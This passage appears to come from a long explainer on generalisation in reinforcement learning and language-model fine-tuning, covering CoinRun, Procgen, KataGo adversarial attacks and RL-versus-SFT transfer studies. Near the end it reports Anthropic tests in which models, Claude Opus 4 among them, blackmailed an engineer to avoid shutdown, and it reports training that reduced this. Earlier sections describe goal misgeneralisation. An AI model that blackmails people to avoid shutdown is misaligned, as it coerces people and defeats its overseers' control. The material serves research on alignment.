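In a simulation of such a system, ordinary imitation accumulated large errors. Random actions, and no action at all, started out worse but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system damped their errors. Learned policies did better with what robotics researchers call action chunking, which means planning several actions at a time (here four or eight) and carrying them out without observing the state in between. Chunking plausibly helps here because a policy that doesn't react to its own small deviations can't amplify them, and the stable system has time to remove them.

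### Tests on new game levels

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent practises with its own policy, so it visits the states that its mistakes lead to, but only in the training environments. For years, researchers commonly trained and tested agents on the same games, so their tests couldn't distinguish an agent that had learned to play from one that had memorised what works in those games.

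In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun to test how well agents play levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the left end of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the right end without hitting an obstacle or a monster. A program generates each level from a number, so the number of possible levels is practically unlimited. The researchers trained each agent for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on a new level every time. They then tested the agents on unseen levels from the same generator. The table gives the share of levels solved.

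| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 76% | 98% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The agents trained on 500 levels had about half a million steps of practice per level, but still failed at least a fifth of new levels. The number of levels seems to have mattered more than the number of steps, as we would expect if each level counts as a single draw from a distribution. Agents needed even more variety in simple mazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, they solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 100,000 training mazes.

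Standard methods for reducing overfitting helped somewhat. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training helped more, and so did rewarding the policy for being less predictable. One plausible reason is that random actions take the agent off its usual path, so it practises in more states of each level.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, known together as Procgen. In the standard test, agents train on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps. Agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Larger networks generalised better, as in CoinRun.

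The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where finishing one level leads to the next, as in classic video games. Training scores improved steadily, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. But tests on the same games with levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

### Why a perfect training policy can be the wrong one

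Training on too few examples also causes overfitting in supervised learning, but Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that reinforcement learning has an additional problem. Even when new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels, the best policy for the training levels may be the wrong kind of policy for the new ones.

One demonstration of this is a guessing game in which an agent sees a photograph of a piece of clothing and has to name it. The agent loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. The photograph determines the answer, so the task is fully observed in the usual sense, meaning that the current state contains everything the best policy needs. An agent can learn to name the training photographs correctly on the first guess, and then what it would do after a wrong guess doesn't affect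 its score on them.

Suppose the game ends after 100 guesses and a new photograph is unclear. Based on the training data, there is a 60% chance that it shows a coat and a 40% chance that it shows a shirt.

- A policy that always gives the same answer to the same picture says "coat" every time. It loses nothing if that is right and 100 points if it is wrong, which is 40 points on average.
- A policy that remembers its failures says "coat" and then "shirt", and loses 0.4 points on average.
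- A policy without memory that chooses at random between the two each time loses about 1 point on average.

In ordinary classification, a model gets only one guess, so the most likely label is the best answer. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, on a task where it could guess again after a wrong answer. On new images, the agent repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended. It did worse than agents that guessed randomly after a failure or eliminated labels one by one, even though all three could have a perfect training score.

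The general argument treats the missing knowledge as a hidden part of the state. Many environments M are consistent with what the agent experienced in training, D. In use, the agent is in one of them but can't tell which. Its expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_M(\pi)\mid D\right],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ now stands for the total reward of policy π in environment M, and the average is over the environments that remain possible. Maximising this is a partially observed problem, even if every single environment is fully observed. The best policy generally has to use memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. It may even choose actions that would be inferior in every possible environment if the agent knew which one it was in.

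Another of their examples illustrates this last point. A robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then reads only 80% of the maps in new zoos correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows, even though that was the worse method in every training zoo.

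Ghosh and colleagues approximated the better objective by training four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalising them for disagreeing. The combined policy can still choose an action if any of the four favours it. After training on 200 levels, it did better on new levels than a standard method in three of four Procgen games and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard agent's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained, random policy, but the new method's score did not.

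The researchers acknowledge that four policies give only a crude estimate of the agent's uncertainty. The argument also matters less as training covers more levels, since fewer environments remain possible. This fits the CoinRun results, where the gap disappeared with enough levels and a large enough network.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a failure they call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts skilfully but pursues something other than what training rewarded. Agents that fail on a new level usually fall into a pit or get stuck instead.

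In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earn the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many varied levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the monsters and pits, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Image classifiers learn similar shortcuts, but "go right" determines a whole sequence of actions.

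An agent moving right often collects the coin by accident, so success rates can be misleading. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may exist only because the standard agent is better at staying alive.

Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues produced the same pattern in different ways:

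- In mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner and ignored the cheese elsewhere.
- In a game that rewards opening chests with keys, agents trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, in 89% of the cases counted.

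The last case shows that the agent need not be at fault, because the training data were consistent with choosing by either colour or shape.

Different parts of the same agent can learn different rules. These agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates when the character was next to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers let the character pass through that wall, the actor kept moving the character right in all 114 cases, away from the place the critic rated highest.

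Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment but behaves more as if it were pursuing some goal than following a fixed habit. They consider this more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse states than one that gets stuck. But "goal" here only describes behaviour. An agent that runs right and jumps over obstacles might have no internal representation of a destination, and experiments in CoinRun can't show whether it has one.

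### Superhuman Go programs and rings of stones

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a leading Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Because the same policy plays both sides during training, the training data consists largely of positions that this policy reaches against itself.

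Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move. The attacking program lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

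The weakness extended beyond particular moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The strategy also beat several other strong programs when played by a human.

KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of self-play games (0.08% at first) started from positions with such rings. This soon made the program almost immune to the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against them (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The table shows how often the attackers won when the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move.

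| Defence | Wins for the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play (KataGo network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A transformer in place of the usual convolutional network | 78% |

All three attackers used rings. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, in position or in the stones inside them, which makes little difference to a human defender. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, an attacker that used less than 5% of the nine-round defender's computing power won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

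The transformer also failed, so Tseng and colleagues rule out convolutional networks as the cause. They consider self-play a likely cause, because a program whose only opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way may never have reason to attack a ring. This is a conjecture, since the researchers didn't measure how often rings occurred in self-play. Rarity probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because the defended programs had trained on many ring positions and still misjudged slightly different ones. They seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule, which amateurs pick up easily. The tests included no network newer than May 2024, so they don't show how later Go programs would do.

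### How much variety helps

The usual response to all these failures is to vary the training environment. Roboticists often do this through domain randomisation, in which a simulator changes properties such as friction and surface textures from one episode to the next. They hope that the real world will then differ from the training episodes no more than those episodes differ from each other.

Suppose a robot learns to push a block to a mark in a simulator where friction never changes. The best policy is a single push of the right strength, but if the real table is more slippery, the block will slide past the mark. If friction varies between episodes and the robot can't see its value, the best policy is to push gently, watch how far the block slides, and adjust. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that domain randomisation, which varies the simulator in this way, may work because it makes the training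 task partially observed, so that policies able to cope with uncertainty score higher in training too. But the uncertainty the developer adds may not match what the agent doesn't know about the real world.

The CoinRun experiments show that the kind of variety matters as well as the amount. The levels differed in layout, obstacles and monsters, but the agents didn't learn to look for the coin because its position never varied. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at reaching it in new places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in a level. Training evidently didn't have to cover every position, as long as the coin wasn't always at the end of the level. In the maze, the agents relied on the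 corner until the cheese appeared across quite a large region.

A developer can easily break such a link only after noticing it. In Go, even knowing about the rings of stones wasn't enough. Perhaps this is because a network can easily recognise a coin but has to follow a ring all the way round to judge it. Success on varied levels of one game also doesn't show that an agent's skill will carry over to another game. Procgen trains and tests a separate agent for each game, so training on 10,000 mazes may produce an agent that can solve new mazes but has learned nothing about the other 15 games.

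In 2025, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when a robot learns by plain imitation, its errors don't grow exponentially if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, provided that the expert's policy is smooth and keeps the system stable. The recordings then show how to return from small deviations, so the expert doesn't have to label the learner's mistakes as in DAgger. The researchers also show that no method can learn reliably from recordings alone if the demonstrations lack this spread and the system is unstable by itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two ways around this negative result: carrying out several actions at a time, and having the expert explore more while recording.

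## When training a language model on one task helps with another

Each Procgen agent learns a single game with its own set of weights. A language model uses the same weights for algebra, programming and conversation, so training on any of these can change how it handles the others. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. They then train this base model further with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning, where it writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

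### How an update for one prompt reaches another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, use a simplified model to show how training spreads from one prompt to another. It turns each prompt x into a list of features φ(x), gives every possible strategy z a score θ_z · φ(x), and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. A gradient step on a training prompt x_i changes the weights θ_z by some multiple of φ(x_i). The scores on another prompt x′ then change in proportion to the overlap

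$$c(x',x_i)=\frac{\phi(x')\cdot\phi(x_i)}{\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}.$$

With an overlap of 0, training on x_i has no effect on x′, and with an overlap of 1, the scores on both prompts change equally. Suppose training on x_i multiplies the odds of choosing algebra over trial and error by 10 on that prompt. It then multiplies the odds by 10^0.8, or about 6.3, on a prompt with an overlap of 0.8, and by about 2 on one with an overlap of 0.3. The features stay fixed in this model, whereas training changes them in a real network. However, a real network also tends to treat prompts alike if it represents them alike.

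The overlap determines how strongly training affects the other prompt, x′, but not whether the effect is good. The model improves on x′ if x′ also calls for algebra, but gets worse if x′ calls for trial and error. When training on one task lowers performance on another, it is called negative transfer, or forgetting if the model loses an ability it had before the training.

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of both forgetting and negative transfer to a later task. A model with 4 billion weights scored 38.3% on a science test after reinforcement learning on science, but only 25.4% after further training on mathematics. It then scored 77.8% in mathematics, while a model that had skipped the science training scored 82.8%.

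### The dispute of 2025

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 11 billion weights to play a card game in which it had to write an equation combining four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. The researchers also trained the model to navigate a city using compass directions, then tested it with commands such as "left" and "slightly right".

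| Accuracy under the new rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation steps, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation steps, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

An accuracy of 1.3% is far worse than choosing a turn at random, so the model probably kept naming compass directions. The contrast was less clear than the title suggests. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had some SFT, which it needed to produce answers in a stable format, and the gain from reinforcement learning in the card game was only about three points.

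Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba. Both methods used the same mathematics problems. In SFT, the model imitated correct solutions by a larger Qwen model, while reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with SFT and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning. On four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the average fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with SFT but rose to 53.2% with reinforcement learning.

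They also examined more than 20 existing models, and measured transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. The models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had higher scores on this index, but it can mislead in two ways:

- One SFT model learned from solutions with long reasoning and another from solutions without it. On the four tests, the model with long reasoning did worse (21.1% against 29.0%), yet its index was much better (−41 against −250), because it had gained far more in mathematics and the index divides by that gain.
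- The reinforcement learning model's score on a planning test, ACPBench, rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. This one test supplied almost nine tenths of the relative gain on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. When Cheng and colleagues tested the same base model, it scored 54.3%, so much of the apparent gain may come from how the model had to present its answers.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to drift. Reinforcement learning changed the output probabilities much less than SFT did, because it works on answers that the model already gives. Drift in the internal representations explains less, because by their measure it was almost as large on the four tests after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after SFT with long reasoning (38.2), although the scores were very different. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated reasoning into skills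 such as calculation and listing cases. Reinforcement learning preserved a more even balance of skills than SFT did, but neither transferred well from mathematics to tasks without reasoning.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

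Training can raise a model's pass@1, its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt, while lowering its pass@1,000, its average chance of solving a problem within 1,000 attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt solves it within N independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but its pass@1,000 falls from almost 100% to 50% because it no longer solves the second problem.

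Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On one test, the base model answered 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it gave at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but does not add new ones. In their experiments, imitating a stronger teacher did extend the range of problems a model could solve, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that SFT only memorises.

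### The same training with opposite results

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported experiments in which each side of this dispute was right some of the time. They used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They also fine-tuned both models on 40,000 solutions by a larger Qwen model. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

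| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, RL | Qwen, SFT | Gemma before | Gemma, RL | Gemma, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| Programming contests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
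| Calling software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| Detecting false answers | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

After reinforcement learning, Gemma's and Qwen's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the fourteen tests outside mathematics, though some of these changes were under a point. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen was a base model.

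Reinforcement learning also caused some forgetting. When prompted for five facts about axolotls, the Qwen base model made one correct call to a software tool. After training on mathematics, it made the same call, then invented the next part of the conversation and repeated the call, which made the answer wrong.

SFT caused much broader losses, but scores of exactly zero probably don't mean a model has lost its knowledge. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 0.0% on one science test but improved from 42.4% to 56.1% on GPQA, which also tests science. On the first test, it may have failed to answer in the expected form or within the 4,096-token limit.

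Pass@N also rose in some cases and fell in others. This table shows it for the Qwen base model, the version trained on mathematics, and a version trained on both mathematics and 5,000 programming problems.

| Test | Base, pass@1 | Base, pass@1,024 | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@1,024 | Maths and code, pass@1 | Maths and code, pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 90.0% | 33.5% | 83.3% | 44.4% | 86.7% |
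| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 76.7% | 24.0% | 83.3% | 31.2% | 90.0% |
| Programming contests | 19.7% | 63.1% | 25.8% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 60.5% |
| GPQA | 36.7% | 100% | 46.0% | 97.5% | 45.4% | 98.5% |
| BoxNet (a puzzle) | 3.8% | 34.0% | 9.9% | 51.0% | 11.2% | 67.0% |

Reinforcement learning does not always narrow what a model can solve. The clearest example is the BoxNet puzzle, where Gemma's pass@1,024 rose from 16% to 30% even though its pass@1 fell.

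The AIME results are much weaker evidence because each year's test has only 30 problems. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model that guesses will get nearly every question right given enough attempts. The small fall on GPQA may only mean that the trained models repeat their wrong answers more consistently.

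One loss in programming was certainly not due to chance. A problem asked for a sum over up to 100,000 numbers, which requires an efficient method such as sorting them first. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and programming, the model failed in all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote was too slow.

### Fewer strategies per question

Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen base model and from the version trained on mathematics. Another language model grouped the answers by their main idea, ignoring notation and arithmetic slips. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training.

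One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a given distance apart. In 16 answers, the base model used binary search eight times, compared all pairs six times, and used a sorted list of positions twice. After training, the model used binary search in all 16 answers.

However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't show that training created these strategies. If the base model uses a strategy 2% of the time, a set of 16 answers will miss it 72% of the time.

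### Which strategies survive training

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a theorem about their simplified model. A strategy is valid on a prompt if it can lead to a correct answer. For a target prompt x′, the support of strategy z is the sum of the overlaps with all the training prompts on which z is valid:

$$\text{support}(z)=\sum_{i:\ z\text{ valid on }x_i} c(x',x_i).$$

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. As β approaches zero, the fully trained model uses only the strategies with the largest support, in the same proportions as the base model did.

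Suppose there are two training problems. One has small numbers, so both algebra (A) and listing all the cases (B) solve it. The other has numbers so large that only algebra works. The target's overlap is 0.8 with the small-number problem and 0.3 with the large-number problem.

| Strategy | From the small-number problem | From the large-number problem | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: algebra | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
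| B: listing the cases | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Reinforcement learning keeps A. If only B solves the target, the model's success rate falls to zero. This happens even though B was valid on the training problem most like the target and no training example counted against it. If A solves the target, the success rate rises to 100%, assuming the model does the algebra correctly. If the large-number problem had no overlap with the target, A and B would tie at 0.8 and the model would keep both.

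A larger penalty makes the loss partial. The odds of B against A on the target are multiplied by about e^(−0.3/β), where 0.3 is the difference in support. If the base model used B 90% of the time, the trained model would still use it about 31% of the time with β = 0.1, but only about three times in a million with β = 0.02.

The theorem also shows how pass@N can increase without the model learning any new strategies. If training raises a valid strategy's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 87%.

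The theorem can't show whether reinforcement learning ever produces new strategies, because the simplified model has a fixed list of strategies, each with a non-zero probability from the start. The theorem also assumes that the training prompts don't overlap. Cheng and colleagues call their results compatible with it, but they didn't measure the overlaps in Qwen or Gemma and use them to predict the losses in advance. Scores are also harder to predict outside the training subject. When Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and extended the runs to 350, the curves predicted later scores reliably in mathematics but less reliably in programming and planning.

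### What imitation leaves out

In the same simplified model, SFT supports only the strategy shown in each example solution. If the teacher solved the small-number problem by algebra, A has a support of 1.1 and B has none, so B disappears even from the small-number problem, where reinforcement learning would have kept it. But if the teacher listed the cases there and used algebra on the large numbers, B has 0.8 and A has 0.3. SFT then keeps B on the target, where reinforcement learning would have lost it. The effect of SFT therefore depends heavily on the teacher, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that SFT harmed Qwen less than Gemma because Qwen's teacher was another Qwen model. Repeating the experiment with a Gemma teacher would test this.

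Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can badly damage a language model. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 1,000 false mathematical statements, each paired with a counterexample. They made the statements by removing a necessary condition from true theorems. The fine-tuned model gave counterexamples to everything. When the prompt matched the style of the training data, the share of 347 true theorems that the model recognised as true fell from 27% to 0%.

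Reinforcement learning then raised this share to 65%, although it also used only false statements. The result depended on the reward. One version gave credit only for an example that contradicted the conclusion. A second also gave partial credit for meeting the statement's conditions, and penalised the model for answering that there was no counterexample. The model found counterexamples equally well with either reward, but with the second it recognised only 34% of the true theorems.

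If imitation preserves only what the examples demonstrate, demonstrating more strategies should help. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested this with the language model OLMo3-7B in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. They selected two equally large sets from one pool of correct solutions, one with varied reasoning and one with similar reasoning. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning on puzzles. On types of puzzle absent from the SFT data, the copy trained on varied solutions scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8. It alone solved 1,133 problems, while the other copy alone solved 53.

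They suggest that variety helps because it lets reinforcement learning learn from more problems. Their method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts, so the model learns nothing from a problem if they all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, a problem gives mixed results less than 1% of the time if the model solves it once in 1,000 tries, but 57% of the time if it solves it once in ten. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned two more copies of OLMo3-7B, one on varied and one on similar solutions from a different collection, and tested both on 64 mathematics training problems before any reinforcement learning. The copy trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 35 problems, and the other copy on 30. The difference is small, but it is in the direction they predicted, even though the copy trained on varied solutions was slightly less accurate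 on average.

### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested each copy on all four. The table shows the gain in percentage points from the first training step to the last.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
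|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any subject helped with mathematics, but logic and puzzles each improved substantially only with training on that same subject. Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model's original training data included a lot of mathematics but few logic problems and puzzles, so almost any further training could bring out its knowledge of mathematics.

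The copies in Yang's study had apparently learned to present answers that they could already work out, which may explain much of their gain in science. The science test was GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%, but the copies started at around 10%. Training on mathematics raised one of them to 19.6%, which is still below guessing. Yet in another study, described below, the same base model scored 43.4% on GPQA before any further training.

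The order of training also matters. The model trained on logic, then mathematics, then science scored 84.0% in mathematics, 36.7% in science and 87.3% in logic. The model trained in the reverse order scored 78.2%, 27.0% and 63.8%. Its low logic score is odd because logic came last, so forgetting can't explain it. Mixing the three subjects gave the best results in science (40.0%) and logic (95.4%).

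Training a language model on games may help it with other tasks more than training it on mathematics or programming does. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 100 games, shown as grids of text symbols. The model then scored 63.5% on a separate collection of reasoning problems, higher than versions trained on mathematics or programming. This contrasts with the agents that learned a single game from scratch. However, the collection is just one test, and its puzzles may resemble games more than they resemble competition mathematics.

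Training a model to look things up in one subject can also help it in another. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 35 billion weights to consult a mathematics textbook while it worked on a proof. Before this training, access to the book lowered the share of proofs it got right from 55.7% to 51.5%. Training raised its accuracy with the book to 79.5%. On probability and statistics, which the training had left out, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 86.7%. On two tests of other tasks involving long documents, the gains were only 1.7 and 2.3 points.

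The trained model still proved 71.7% without any book, so more than half of its overall gain came from better reasoning rather than better use of the book. It proved 75.2% with a different book on the same subject, so some of the remaining gain did not depend on the usual book.

### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answer. Nobody can write such a program for advice or conversation, so developers score those responses with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well training on each kind of task carries over to the other. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied the prompts and the reward separately.

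| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

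Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved conversation less than half as much as training on chat did. Changing only the reward made little difference when the prompts were mathematics problems, presumably because answers to them vary little in the ways that a reward model judges. Training on mathematics was still slightly better for the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7% on AIME).

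Better formatting doesn't explain these gains in mathematics. Only 1.8% of the base model's MATH500 answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, while errors in reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%. Training on chat is very unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics. More likely, the model already knew how to solve these problems, and a reward model trained on human preferences also gives higher scores to careful, correct answers. The conversation scores come from another language model, which may share some of the reward model's biases.

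### How far trained character carries over

All these experiments used models with 1.7 to 35 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen family, and usually trained them on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of problems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has studied the related question of whether training its own, more capable models to behave well in some situations makes them behave well in others.

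Anthropic tested its models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*, an older model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. A developer could get such a result by training on the test's scenarios, but Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on similar cases improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits.

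Training on a less similar task worked better. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise users who faced an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. In the test, the AI itself faced such a dilemma, yet this training cut its misbehaviour to about zero. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

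Including the reasons for good behaviour in the training data seems to help. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses reduced it to 3%. Training on about 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the test. A model trained on examples of good behaviour in one kind of scenario can learn a rule that applies only there, much as the fine-tuned Qwen model learned to answer every theorem with a counterexample. It is harder to fit such a narrow rule to advice that covers many different dilemmas and gives reasons.

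Earlier training documents also affect which rule a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the specification in the documents. The fine-tuning examples were evidently consistent with several sets of values, just as photographs with a red pixel were consistent with both the correct rule and the XOR rule.

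These methods have not solved the problem in general. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success on blackmail, because the researchers knew which failure they wanted to remove and could test whether a training set removed it. Developers cannot choose training data this way for failures that nobody has thought to test for.

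## How a trained model can learn a new task while it is being used

Developers can't train a model for a task nobody has thought of, but the model can still learn about the task while it is being used. A little evidence may be enough. A single labelled image with a yellow pixel would have distinguished the correct rule for cats and dogs from the XOR rule, and the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation hold because the learner never sees such a label. A model that receives a few examples of the new task, or can act and observe the results, has some of the missing information, but it also needs a way to use that information.

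### Fitting a line with fixed weights

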